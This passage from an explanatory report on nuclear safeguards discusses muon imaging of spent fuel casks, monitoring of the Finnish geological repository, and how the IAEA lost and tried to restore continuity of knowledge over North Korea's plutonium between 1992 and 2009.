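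*Results on re-verification tests of spent fuel casks with muon tomography* (Bonomi, 2025) presents the first muon reconstruction from real data at an interim store. *Experimental results of muon tomography of spent nuclear fuel casks* (Andreetto, Aymanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method based on muon absorption could distinguish fuel from dummies, but the method based on muon deflection performed very differently on real data than in simulation. The talk also examined how the detectors' limited coverage affects the images.

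That discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the many results that come only from simulation. *Fast verification of spent nuclear fuel dry casks using cosmic ray muons* (2021) estimates that one missing assembly could be detected in about an hour without a full image. *Cosmic ray muon computed tomography of spent nuclear fuel* (2016) estimates that a detector completely surrounding the cask could locate missing assemblies in less than two days. *Methodologies for imaging a used nuclear fuel dry storage cask* (2018) puts the detection limit at a quarter of an assembly, given enough time.

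Researchers have used newer simulations to study whether muon imaging can detect single rods. Braunroth, Berner and colleagues (2021), in *Muon Radiography to Visualise Individual Fuel Rods in Sealed Casks*, found that they could identify a missing rod in some positions. Pérez Prada (2026) argues that a complete inspection has to detect single rods, which requires a resolution finer than 2 mm. *Residual diffusion for fine-structure enhancement in low-count accelerator-based muon imaging* (2026) replaces cosmic rays with an idealised muon beam. However, its simulated cask contains solid blocks of fuel rather than rods, and an inspector would need a muon accelerator at the storage site.

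### How much an image can settle

Muon imaging adds no radiation and leaves the cask closed, so workers receive their dose while setting up and moving the detectors. Most of the expense is the instrument and the time it is in use, which is acceptable for one cask but a serious problem if a camera failure affects a whole hall.

Suppose the hall contains 50 casks. Krieger and colleagues assume that each of the larger assemblies, from pressurised water reactors, contains 9 kg of plutonium, so a diverter would need to take only one. Sampling then saves little work, because inspectors would have to examine 45 casks for a 90% chance of including the right one. That would take one instrument about eleven years at the Idaho pace, or nearly three at four times that pace.

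Inspectors also have to decide which defects to look for. With the same 9 kg per assembly and 250 rods in each, taking ten rods from each of 23 assemblies would yield a significant quantity from a single cask. An image that shows only missing assemblies would probably not reveal this. But the diverter would have to open the cask in a pool or hot cell, remove 230 rods and close it again. If the gap lasted one night and no cask could have left the hall, inspectors can reasonably concentrate on whether whole assemblies are missing or someone swapped the cask. They can't limit their checks this way if the gap lasted a year at a site with a working pool.

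Muon imaging could also miss some dummy assemblies, because it detects a material's density and composition but not its radioactivity. A lighter dummy should stand out, but an assembly of fresh uranium fuel would look much like a spent one. Fresh fuel emits far less radiation, so a neutron measurement might expose the substitution, especially if the diverter had replaced many assemblies. Using both methods is therefore better than either alone. For now, I expect muon imaging to be most useful for deciding which casks to reopen.

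### Fuel that goes underground

Inspectors cannot reopen a spent fuel container once it is sealed in a geological repository. Workers weld the fuel into metal canisters at an encapsulation plant, take the canisters several hundred metres underground and eventually backfill the tunnels. In October 2026, Finland granted the waste company Posiva a licence to operate such a facility at Olkiluoto. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) describes the licence as the first for a spent fuel repository anywhere. Disposal has not begun. EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) reports that Posiva must first complete its commissioning tests and have the regulator approve them.

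Re-measuring fuel is unrealistic once it is in a disposal canister, and impossible once the canister is in the repository, according to Finch, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) in *Effective Access Monitoring at Geological Repositories*. The last measurement before the fuel goes into the canister is therefore even more important than the last one before fuel goes into a cask. In Finland, this measurement will combine two techniques, described as complementary by Virta, Bubba and colleagues (2023) in *In-air and in-water performance comparison of Passive Gamma Emission Tomography*. Gamma tomography views each assembly from 360 angles to check the individual rods, and a second method checks the fissile content.

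Access to a canister may not be quite impossible during the first stage underground. NEI Magazine reports that in a Finnish trial run with non-radioactive test elements, which began in August 2024, Posiva brought one canister back to the encapsulation plant as planned. While the tunnel is open, a canister can be recovered, with expense and delay, though opening it would still mean cutting through the weld. After the tunnel is backfilled, recovery would require mining.

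### Watching the ways out

Finch and colleagues expect no monitoring devices underground, so the devices have to cover the four routes to the surface in their model repository. At the ramp they recommend cameras, paired radiation monitors, infrared cameras and a weighing scale. The excavation shaft gets a similar set without the scale. The main lift and the ventilation shaft each get a camera and a radiation monitor, although the ventilation shaft's equipment could not lift a canister.

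A combination of different monitoring devices is harder to defeat than several devices of the same kind. For example, thick shielding might hide a canister from a radiation monitor, but it would add weight that a scale could detect. Shielding is a concern because fuel emits less radiation as it ages, and a diverter might hide a canister among the excavated rock that leaves the site every day.

The plan assumes that there are no undeclared exits from the repository and that nobody can open a canister underground. If somebody could, they might remove single assemblies in much smaller loads. Inspectors check both assumptions through design information verification, visiting the site to see whether the facility is built and used as the state declared. The state also declares a restricted zone in the surrounding rock where nobody may excavate, and inspectors can monitor it with seismic sensors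 and satellite images.

### Identifying a canister

Inspectors also want to know that the canister going underground is the one that left the encapsulation plant. Engraving a number on the outside might start corrosion, which is unacceptable because the canister has to stay intact for a very long time. Weight and radiation are poor ways to tell canisters apart, because operators try to load them alike.

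In their 2018 paper, Finch and colleagues compare three techniques, none of which had got beyond a prototype at that time:

- A reflective tag contains mineral particles scattered at random in clear adhesive. It is easy to apply, but it may not last for the decades that a repository operates.
- Notches cut inside the lid can be read with ultrasound in about five minutes. The random flow of copper in the weld adds a feature that is very hard to copy. Two scanners would cost an estimated €20,000.
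- A tungsten plate with a pattern of holes sits between the inner and outer lids, and the fuel's own gamma rays reveal the pattern. Readings take longer as the fuel decays.

The ultrasonic method seems the most useful for continuity of knowledge. Anyone who opened the canister would have to destroy the weld, and a new weld would have a different pattern.

### Permission to weld

Mistakes become very expensive to correct after welding, so it makes sense to look for gaps just before it. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, are developing a system to do this in near real time at the Finnish plant. Murtezi, of the European Commission, describes instruments along the fuel's whole route and software that compares their data with the operator's declarations at agreed points.

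The operator gets notice to weld a canister only if the measurements, camera images and radiation readings match what it has declared. If a camera has failed or a reading is missing, the operator gets no notice, and inspectors can remeasure the assemblies while they are still accessible. Haddal and colleagues describe a similar precaution for waste that reaches a repository after its monitoring has failed. The waste is set aside under seal or surveillance until the IAEA has re-verified it. *Verifying Spent Fuel Containers Before Deep Geological Storage with Cosmic Ray Muons* (2019) finds, in simulation, that muons could be used to check a sealed canister at that stage.

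This is probably the best of the responses, because it finds many failures while they can still be remedied. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* describes a system meant to evaluate the data without delaying the plant and to prompt inspectors to act only at key points. Its weakness is commercial pressure, since there would be a strong temptation to loosen the criteria if false alarms regularly stopped the welding. The system also can't detect false data that agree with a false declaration.

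### Can redundancy replace re-measurement?

The case for redundancy is that several good devices will almost never fail together. If two devices fail independently, and each is out of action in one monitoring period in a thousand, both will be out in one period in a million. That rate seems low enough to do without a second measurement.

But failures often have a shared cause. If 5% of them come from events that disable every device at once, both devices will be out in about 51 periods in a million, and adding a third device reduces this only to about 50. With monthly periods, the chance that both devices are out at least once in a century is about 6%, compared with 0.1% if the failures were independent. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever shared causes account for more than a tiny fraction of failures.

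Designers can remove some shared causes of failure. Batteries protect against a power cut, passive seals against a software fault, and separate data links against a broken cable. It is much harder to design for a flood, a war or a government that turns inspectors away. Redundancy also does not help if the original measurement was wrong, because every later device would then be protecting a false baseline.

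A canister weighs around 20 tonnes, and digging one out of a backfilled tunnel would take a long time and leave traces. If every monitoring device failed for a week, inspectors could examine the tunnel entrances and the backfill, and an undisturbed tunnel would be strong evidence that the canisters were still inside. They would have much less evidence about canisters in open tunnels or waiting at the surface, which could be moved in days without leaving a trace. It would be worth keeping a hot cell available for these canisters and delaying the backfill until inspectors had confirmed that the monitoring record was complete.

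## North Korea from 1992 to 2003

In December 2002, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and sent the inspectors home. A pond there held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several weapons. The break in monitoring was clearly deliberate. It also made an older problem worse, because inspectors had never been able to establish how much plutonium North Korea produced before they first arrived in 1992.

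### The 1992 discrepancy

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and on 4 May it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included about 100 grams of plutonium, which North Korean officials said they had extracted in a single operation in 1990 from a few damaged fuel rods. The rods came from a small reactor at Yongbyon, usually called the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output of five megawatts. The extraction, known as reprocessing, took place in a large unfinished plant nearby that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

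Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the results contradicted the declaration.

The wipes gave dates. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is close to

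e^(λt) − 1

where λ is the decay rate, about 5% a year. The ratio is therefore about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single operation in 1990 should have given a single date, but the IAEA's analyses suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The mix of isotopes was wrong as well. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor contains a larger share of plutonium-240, and plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same share. At Yongbyon the shares differed, so some of the waste must have come from other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that don't match (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other plutonium and other waste that matched them.

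The isotope ratios did not show how much extra plutonium there was, because a ratio is the same in a milligram as in a kilogram. Blix told the Council that the analysis could not distinguish grams from kilograms. There were at most a few tens of grams if the extra plutonium came from a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union, but there could have been several kilograms if it came from the 5 MWe reactor.

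North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation of the fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove box measurements. That seems right, since old waste in a tank could change the mix of isotopes there but would hardly affect the dates of particles in a glove box.

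More waste samples could have helped to settle the quantity of plutonium. Blix said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so ten kilograms would leave some 2,000 cubic metres, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Satellite pictures showed two likely waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a two-storey building with soil banked up around its lower floor, so IAEA officials who visited it in September 1992 saw only one storey. North Korea said that both sites were military and refused to let inspectors take samples.

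According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency's board found on 1 April 1993 that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended it in June, just before it would have taken effect.

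Continuity of knowledge could not have helped with this dispute, because nobody had a baseline for the years before 1992.

### What a rod's position would have revealed

The fuel still in the reactor provided another way to check North Korea's account. North Korea said that nearly all of the first load, from 1986, was still there. But the reactor had shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, and American officials suspected that North Korea had removed fuel then and later extracted plutonium from it.

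Albright estimated that the missing fuel would have contained between 7 and 14 kg of plutonium. The isotopes in the IAEA's samples implied fuel with 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne of uranium, and North Korea would have removed about 25 tonnes if it had replaced half the core, or about 50 if it had replaced all of it. By North Korea's account, it had removed only about 70 damaged rods, containing 0.13 kg of plutonium.

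Inspectors could have tested these accounts by measuring burn-up, the energy that fuel has produced per tonne, but to interpret the results they needed to know where each rod had been in the core. The core had 812 vertical channels, each holding a stack of up to ten rods, and rods near the centre reached several times the burn-up of rods near the edge. Suppose a rod has a burn-up of 400 megawatt-days per tonne (an invented figure). That might be normal after eight years at the edge, but at the centre it would be far too low and would suggest that the rod had been there only since 1989.

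The IAEA therefore wanted a few hundred rods from chosen positions. It could have used their burn-ups to map the core roughly and compare the result with the pattern expected from a single load in use since 1986. A partial replacement would have appeared as a region of unexpectedly low burn-up. North Korea had told the IAEA that the control rods made irradiation lopsided in the early years. Lopsided irradiation would have made the map harder to interpret, especially as North Korea supplied no operating records to support its account.

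On 12 May 1994, North Korea told the IAEA that it had already started unloading the reactor. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but not select rods. It had earlier said that unloading would take two months, but it worked around the clock with a new, faster machine and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. The UN Security Council expressed grave concern that the IAEA would lose its chance to select rods and set them aside. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it was too late to do so.

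North Korea disputed this. Pak (1994), who headed the country's atomic energy department, argued in *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative* that later measurement was still possible. Pak wrote that operators put 40 rods from four channels into each basket and recorded the channels, the order of the rods and the position of each basket in the pond, and that IAEA inspectors confirmed these records every day. North Korea had also pointed out, in a paper circulated by the IAEA, that two of the agency's cameras were watching the core and the refuelling machine.

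The IAEA answered that any later measurement would depend on operators' records that it could not verify, and that nobody could reconstruct the arrangement of the core. The agency's argument was stronger, because the measurements were meant to test the operator's account of the reactor's past, which is difficult if the operator also supplies the position of every rod. The inspectors' daily checks might have helped, but they could not replace selecting the rods and securing them immediately.

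The refusal was also a bargaining position. In May, North Korea had offered, in a message circulated by the IAEA, to allow the selection of rods if a new round of talks with the United States went ahead. Pak wrote that the question of the core's history would resolve itself once North Korea's "unique status", the result of its suspended withdrawal from the treaty, ended.

The rods went into a pond under IAEA surveillance, so the unloading does not seem to have moved any plutonium beyond the agency's monitoring. Inspectors still knew the current stock of rods, but the rods could no longer provide the best evidence of past activity.

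### Lifetime production from graphite

When operators replace a reactor's fuel, they usually leave the graphite around it in place. In the 5 MWe reactor, graphite blocks slow the neutrons and contain traces of boron, which is naturally 19.9% boron-10 and 80.1% boron-11. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly changes. Since neutrons also produce plutonium in the fuel next to the graphite, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 indicates how much plutonium that part of the reactor has produced in its lifetime, including plutonium in fuel that was removed long ago.

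*A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, a primer from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, explains that the method does not need a detailed operating history, although having one reduces the uncertainty. *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang, 2011) sets out the steps for Yongbyon. Inspectors would drill out samples about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long and measure their boron isotope ratios with a mass spectrometer. A computer model of the reactor would convert each ratio into an amount of plutonium per cubic centimetre of nearby fuel. Inspectors would then fit a smooth three-dimensional function to these values and add up the plutonium over the whole core.

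Kang tried this with simulated samples from 200 places in a quarter of the core. In one channel, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 fell from its natural value of about 0.25 to 0.05 near the ends and 0.003 in the middle. The estimated total was 42.8 kg of plutonium, within 1.1% of the 42.4 kg in the simulation that had supplied the samples. This is a good test of the conversion and the summation, but it does not show how well anyone knows the real reactor.

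De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, reduce the relationship to one approximate formula:

m = 31.96 ln(R) − 44.97

Here m is the reactor's lifetime plutonium production in kilograms, and R is the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10, the inverse of Kang's ratio. In fresh graphite R is about 4, which makes m roughly zero. A ratio of 10 corresponds to about 29 kg and a ratio of 14 to about 39 kg. The formula contains a logarithm because the remaining boron-10 falls by a fixed fraction, about 3%, with each additional kilogram of plutonium produced.

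In principle, this could have settled the question of 1989. If measurements of the graphite indicated a total of 39 kg of plutonium and the rods unloaded in 1994 contained 29 kg, about 10 kg must have left the reactor earlier.

Uncertainty about how the reactor was run affects the plutonium estimate more than errors in measuring the boron. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate that even a 2% error in the boron ratio would shift an estimate of 77 kg by less than 1 kg. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values for burn-up, power and nuclear data. The uncertainty was 3.4% if inspectors knew the fuel's typical burn-up fairly well and 8.4% if they had only a broad range. For one hypothetical measurement, a rough scaling to the whole core gave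 57 to 62 kg in the first case and 51 to 62 kg in the second. The widths of these ranges correspond to about one weapon and three weapons, at 4 kg each. Jung and Göttsche left out some known sources of error, such as the exact size of the fuel rods, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

If the reactor had produced about 40 kg of plutonium by 1994, an uncertainty of 8.4% would be 3.4 kg. Inspectors could then distinguish a missing 7 kg from almost nothing if they also knew how much plutonium was in the rods, but they could not confirm a declaration of 0.13 kg, which is far smaller than the uncertainty.

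The reactor's later operation makes it harder to determine what happened in 1989, because the uncertainty grows with the total amount of plutonium produced. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that the reactor had produced 77 kg by 2020. An uncertainty of 8.4% in that total is 6.5 kg, nearly as much as Albright's lower figure for 1989. The doubt about 1989 also affects their estimate of North Korea's plutonium stockpile in 2020, which rises from about 40 kg to about 46 kg if North Korea replaced the whole core in 1989.

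Researchers have tested the method successfully on graphite from American and British reactors, but the results for Yongbyon all come from simulations. Even a perfect measurement there would give only the total amount of plutonium produced, not when it was produced or where it went.

### What the freeze let inspectors see

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States agreed to provide two reactors less suited to making weapons material, and 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year while the reactors were being built. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), the freeze covered the 5 MWe reactor, the plant that made its fuel, the reprocessing plant and two larger, unfinished reactors. Four other facilities and one smaller location were not frozen but remained under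 ordinary safeguards.

The IAEA kept inspectors in the country throughout. According to an IAEA account, they usually worked in pairs for about two weeks at a time and could carry out surprise inspections within an hour, while 15 cameras watched the frozen facilities day and night. Monitoring was comparatively easy because the facilities were supposed to stay idle. Steam from a cooling tower or a broken seal on a reprocessing cell would have alerted inspectors without any need to measure plutonium.

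The fuel was more difficult because its magnesium alloy casing corrodes in water. After more than two years in the pond, pieces of casing and uranium had broken off. Wolfsthal's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) describes how American contractors then packed the rods into 400 stainless steel cans, about 20 to a can, under IAEA monitoring. They filled the cans with argon and a little oxygen to slow the corrosion, bolted them shut and put them in underwater racks, which the IAEA sealed. Each can had a serial number and a record of how many rods it contained.

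North Korea strictly limited measurements during this work. Inspectors could take a basic gamma reading of each rod, which showed that it had been in a reactor, and weigh it to check that it was uranium metal. They could not record a detailed gamma spectrum, which would have helped show how long the rod had spent in the reactor and provided a "fingerprint" for later comparison. North Korea also continued to bar inspectors from the two suspected waste sites.

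The baseline for the freeze was therefore a count of irradiated rods, not a measurement of their plutonium. Every figure for their plutonium content comes from modelling the reactor. Albright estimated 25 ± 8 kg, and Wolfsthal uses 25 to 30 kg. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculate 27.6 ± 1.8 kg, but they get this narrower range by assuming that no fuel left the reactor before 1994.

For the eight years of the freeze, the IAEA had good evidence that North Korea was not reprocessing these rods or making more plutonium at Yongbyon. The freeze did not help the IAEA verify the 1992 declaration, which was as doubtful in 2002 as before the freeze. The Agreed Framework postponed that verification, which was probably necessary to get the freeze at all.

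### December 2002

Kerr, in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, describes how the arrangement broke down. In October 2002, the United States said North Korea had admitted to having a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea denied making any such admission. On 14 November, the American-led consortium carrying out the Agreed Framework suspended oil deliveries. The IAEA's board passed a resolution calling on North Korea to clarify the enrichment reports, and on 4 December the agency received a letter from North Korea rejecting the resolution.

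The IAEA's report on the following weeks, dated 30 December, gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 December | North Korea writes that it is lifting the freeze. It asks the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras, and says it may otherwise act alone. The IAEA urges it not to and proposes an urgent technical meeting. |
| 14 December | North Korea replies that the freeze is not a matter for the IAEA, and asks inspectors to be present to remove and collect the equipment. The IAEA asks for time to work out which devices have to stay. |
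| 21 December | North Korea cuts most of the seals and disables surveillance equipment at the 5 MWe reactor. It also removes the devices guarding 20 damaged spent fuel rods in dry storage. The IAEA sends a list of equipment that safeguards still require. |
| 22 December | North Korea cuts all the seals and disables all the cameras at the spent fuel pond, which holds more than 8,000 rods. |
| 23 December | North Korea cuts seals on equipment and large quantities of nuclear scrap at the fuel plant. |
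| 23–24 December | North Korea removes seals and disables cameras at the reprocessing plant, where they covered a small amount of plutonium oxide and some plutonium in waste tanks. It tells inspectors that the reactor will restart in one to two months. |
| 26 December | The IAEA asks to put the seals and cameras back. It gets no answer. |
| 27 December | North Korea tells the inspectors to leave and announces that it will prepare the reprocessing plant for operation. The IAEA replies that its inspectors need to stay. |
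| 28 December | North Korea says it will not respond to that letter and tells the inspectors to go immediately. |
| 31 December | The last two inspectors leave. |

The exchange of 14 December involved two separate agreements. The freeze came from an agreement with the United States, and North Korea could argue that ending it was a matter between the two governments. But many of the seals and cameras that monitored the freeze were also used for the safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which was still in force. The IAEA had offered to separate the two functions. In some places this would have meant more monitoring, because a running reactor needs more inspection than a sealed one, and the agency wanted inspectors present while North Korea loaded the fuel.

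The start of the gap was unusually well documented. Inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors took home the cut seals, along with the tapes and video cards from all 15 cameras. They knew when monitoring at Yongbyon had stopped and who was responsible, whereas inspectors at the store with the snapped wire had to work out when someone could have used the door unseen. No date was set for inspectors to return to Yongbyon.

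### North Korea's reasons

North Korea defended its actions by saying that it needed the reactor for electricity and that the United States had broken the Agreed Framework first. A government spokesman cited the suspended oil deliveries and President George W. Bush's description of North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", and accused Washington of targeting the country for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. When North Korea announced its immediate withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, it said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons "at this stage".

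The complaint about security had some basis. The Agreed Framework required the United States to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but Kerr reports that a leaked American review named North Korea as a country the United States should be prepared to use them against.

The technical explanation for the reprocessing plant was much weaker. North Korea said the plant would help store the spent fuel from its reactors safely once they were running. Fuel of this type does store badly, so operators normally reprocess it. But the existing rods were already in sealed cans, the 5 MWe reactor had not restarted, and the two larger reactors were years from completion.

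### What the IAEA concluded and what others inferred

On 30 December the IAEA reported that it could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, or that it had declared all of it. The IAEA had no evidence that anyone had moved the rods, so it did not report that they had been moved. It said it could restore continuity of knowledge only if North Korea let it reinstall seals and cameras at the reactor, the pond and the reprocessing plant, and measure the nuclear material.

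A month later, outsiders knew little more. News outlets reported that American satellites had detected trucks moving fuel rods at Yongbyon, but the trucks could have been taking spent fuel to the reprocessing plant or fresh fuel to the reactor. Wolfsthal found no public evidence that North Korea had opened the cans, but noted that American officials were confident they could detect the start of reprocessing from outside.

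De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, writing in 2021, treat it as settled that North Korea restarted the reactor in 2003 and reprocessed the fuel unloaded in 1994. This is very likely right, but it is a reconstruction by outside analysts, and the IAEA could not have established it from its own record in December 2002. The 2006 nuclear test gives it only limited support, because the 6 kg of plutonium that De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume the test used could also have come from fuel removed in 1989, if North Korea removed any.

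The time North Korea would have needed to do this is easier to estimate. According to Wolfsthal, its technicians could open and empty at most 8 to 10 cans a day with all four workstations running, so all 400 would take 40 to 50 days. Two of the stations were in poor condition and the technicians had never used a third efficiently, so the job could take up to four times as long. The 8,000 rods contained 27.6 kg of plutonium, so a can of 20 rods contained about 69 g, and 116 cans contained a significant quantity. Emptying those 116 cans would have taken between 12 and 58 days. At the slowest rate, this would have taken longer than reprocessing the fuel from them. Albright estimated that the reprocessing plant could handle the whole load in as little as three and a half months, which means about a month for the fuel from 116 cans.

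### What restoring the freeze would have required

Wolfsthal, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, presented his analysis on 27 January 2003, less than four weeks after the inspectors left. In it, he considered what inspectors would have to do if North Korea agreed to a new freeze.

The unfinished reactors were the simplest to deal with, since inspectors could check for new construction and nothing there was urgent. At the 5 MWe reactor, the work depended on whether the reactor had restarted. If it had not, North Korea could take out the fresh fuel and return it to storage, and the IAEA could verify this with basic methods. If it had, there would be a new load of spent fuel to unload, cool and put into cans.

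In the best case for the pond, inspectors would find all the cans in place and apparently unopened. They could then look for signs of disturbance:

- A fine layer of silt had settled on the cans and the floor of the pond, and moving the cans would probably have disturbed it.
- Each lid had about 20 bolts, which might be damaged or missing if someone had opened it.
- Opened cans would probably have lost their argon and oxygen mixture, and swapping the fuel would have released a lot of sediment into the water.
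- Records gave the contents of every can and the weight of between a quarter and a third of them.

A diverter might get any one of these right, but would find it hard to get them all right in 400 cans. Wolfsthal thinks refilling the cans to deceive inspectors could easily double the time needed to empty them. But he warns that verifying the rods to the highest confidence could take months or years, and that complete certainty might be impossible because nobody had recorded a fingerprint for each rod. Inspectors would have to rely partly on circumstantial evidence and judgement.

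If reprocessing had begun, inspectors would have to draw up a material balance by adding together the undissolved fuel, the material inside the plant, and the plutonium and waste that had come out. The IAEA had long experience of monitoring reprocessing plants, but it normally installed its instruments before a plant started and studied the pipes for places where someone could divert material. At Yongbyon, inspectors would arrive after reprocessing had begun and have to rely on North Korean operating records, which they could only partly check by taking samples.

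### Eight rods from the pond

Wolfsthal's months or years apply to the highest level of confidence, rod by rod. Detecting the loss of one significant quantity is a far smaller task. In the formula for sample sizes used earlier for the store with the broken seal, N is now 8,000 rods and M is 8 kg. Taking 27.6 kg as the total, each rod contains an average of 3.45 g, so a diverter would need 2,319 rods, or 29% of them. For a 90% detection probability,

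n = 8,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/2,319)) = 7.9

which rounds up to eight rods. The formula is slightly cautious when such a large share of the items is missing, and the actual detection probability is about 94%. Eight is also the answer if the diverter takes whole cans and inspectors open a random sample of the 400.

As at the store, the formula assumes perfect instruments. A missing rod or a steel dummy would be obvious, and the basic gamma reading would expose a rod of fresh uranium. A rod irradiated briefly in the restarted reactor might pass, and detecting it would require better measurements. The diverter could also choose the rods with the most plutonium. If those contained twice the average, 1,160 rods would be enough, and inspectors would need to measure 16 rods instead of eight. If they contained three times the average, inspectors would need to measure 24. An inspection team with access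 to the pond could easily measure that many.

Inspectors could repair the gap in monitoring, however long it lasted, as long as the rods stayed in the pond. In a few days, they could have ruled out with good confidence the wholesale removal of enough plutonium for a weapon. This would not have settled the question of 1989, which did not arise from the gap.

Reprocessing removed this option, because the rods could not be counted once North Korea had dissolved them. The question became how much plutonium had gone in, which nobody had measured, and how much had come out, which depended on how much ended up in the waste. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume a loss of 10% in reprocessing, which would leave 24.8 kg out of 27.6 kg. But in the small operation that North Korea declared in 1992, it had recovered about 0.09 kg out of 0.13 kg, a loss of 31%. A 31% loss in 2003 would have left 19.1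 kg.

If North Korea had then invited inspectors back, shown them 19.1 kg of plutonium and said that the rest was in the waste, it could have been telling the truth. It could also have recovered 24.8 kg and hidden 5.7 kg, more than the 4 kg that Jung and Göttsche count as one weapon. To find out, inspectors would have had to measure the plutonium in about 5,500 cubic metres of waste, based on Blix's figure of 200 cubic metres per kilogram. Wolfsthal also warned that if North Korea sent the new waste to the two sites it had kept closed since 1992, it would dilute the old waste there, and with it some of the remaining evidence of what happened before the inspectors first arrived.

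## North Korea from 2007 to 2009 and after

IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, four and a half years after North Korea expelled them. By then North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, and the 8,000 rods that the inspectors had left in the pond were gone. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and has not let the agency back in since.

### Monitoring an idle complex

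In February 2007, at six-party talks with South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia, North Korea agreed to shut down and seal Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring. The agency and North Korea then worked out what they called an ad hoc arrangement. An IAEA team arrived on 14 July and confirmed three days later that five facilities had stopped work. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2007) sets out what inspectors did at each one:

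| Facility | Monitoring | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication plant | Containment and surveillance, photographs, access to the uranium | Uranium powder, ingots and fresh fuel rods |
| Reprocessing plant | Containment and surveillance, radiation monitors, photographs | New equipment, uranium solutions, waste |
| 5 MWe reactor | The same, covering the core and the routes by which spent fuel leaves it | One load of fuel in the core and a few damaged rods outside it |
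| Unfinished 50 MWe reactor | Photographs and regular visits | No construction since 2002 |
| Unfinished 200 MWe reactor at Taechon | Photographs and regular visits | No construction since 2002 |

This equipment could show whether anyone restarted the facilities after July 2007, but not what had happened in the previous four and a half years, when North Korea had made plutonium and removed it. North Korea declared that the only fuel at the reactor was the load in the core and the damaged rods, so inspectors could no longer count the rods from 1994. The IAEA's account of the stock at the reprocessing plant mentions uranium solutions and waste but no separated plutonium. Since 2002, North Korea had added a production line there that turned plutonium oxide into metal and cast it. North Korea told the inspectors that any further work on the metal took place elsewhere.

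Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, visited Yongbyon in February 2008. Hecker (2008) wrote in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* that the workshops that shaped the metal for weapons were outside the complex. Officials told him that they were not ready to declare those sites.

The arrangement was also narrower than safeguards. The IAEA did not know whether North Korea still belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it did, its comprehensive safeguards agreement was still in force; otherwise, only an older agreement applied, covering a Soviet-supplied research reactor at Yongbyon and its fuel. According to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2008), inspectors had not visited that reactor since December 2002. The agency told its members that it had applied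 no safeguards in North Korea since that month, although its inspectors were at Yongbyon throughout 2008.

The monitoring produced one useful new baseline. From November 2007, North Korean workers disabled the plants under American supervision, removing equipment so that a restart would take longer. As part of this work, they began unloading the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods, at first 80 a day and later 30. North Korea said it slowed the work in response to late deliveries of promised aid. American specialists installed gamma and neutron detectors to track the rods as they left the building. By August 2008 the IAEA had measured more than half of the rods and observed their transfer to the pond. Hecker estimated that the whole load contained 10 to 12 kg of plutonium.

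### Thirty kilograms or fifty

North Korean officials told Hecker that in November 2007 they had reported to the United States a total of 30 kg of separated plutonium. His own estimate, based on earlier visits, was 40 to 50 kg. He considered 30 kg enough for four or five bombs, so the difference would be enough for roughly two or three more.

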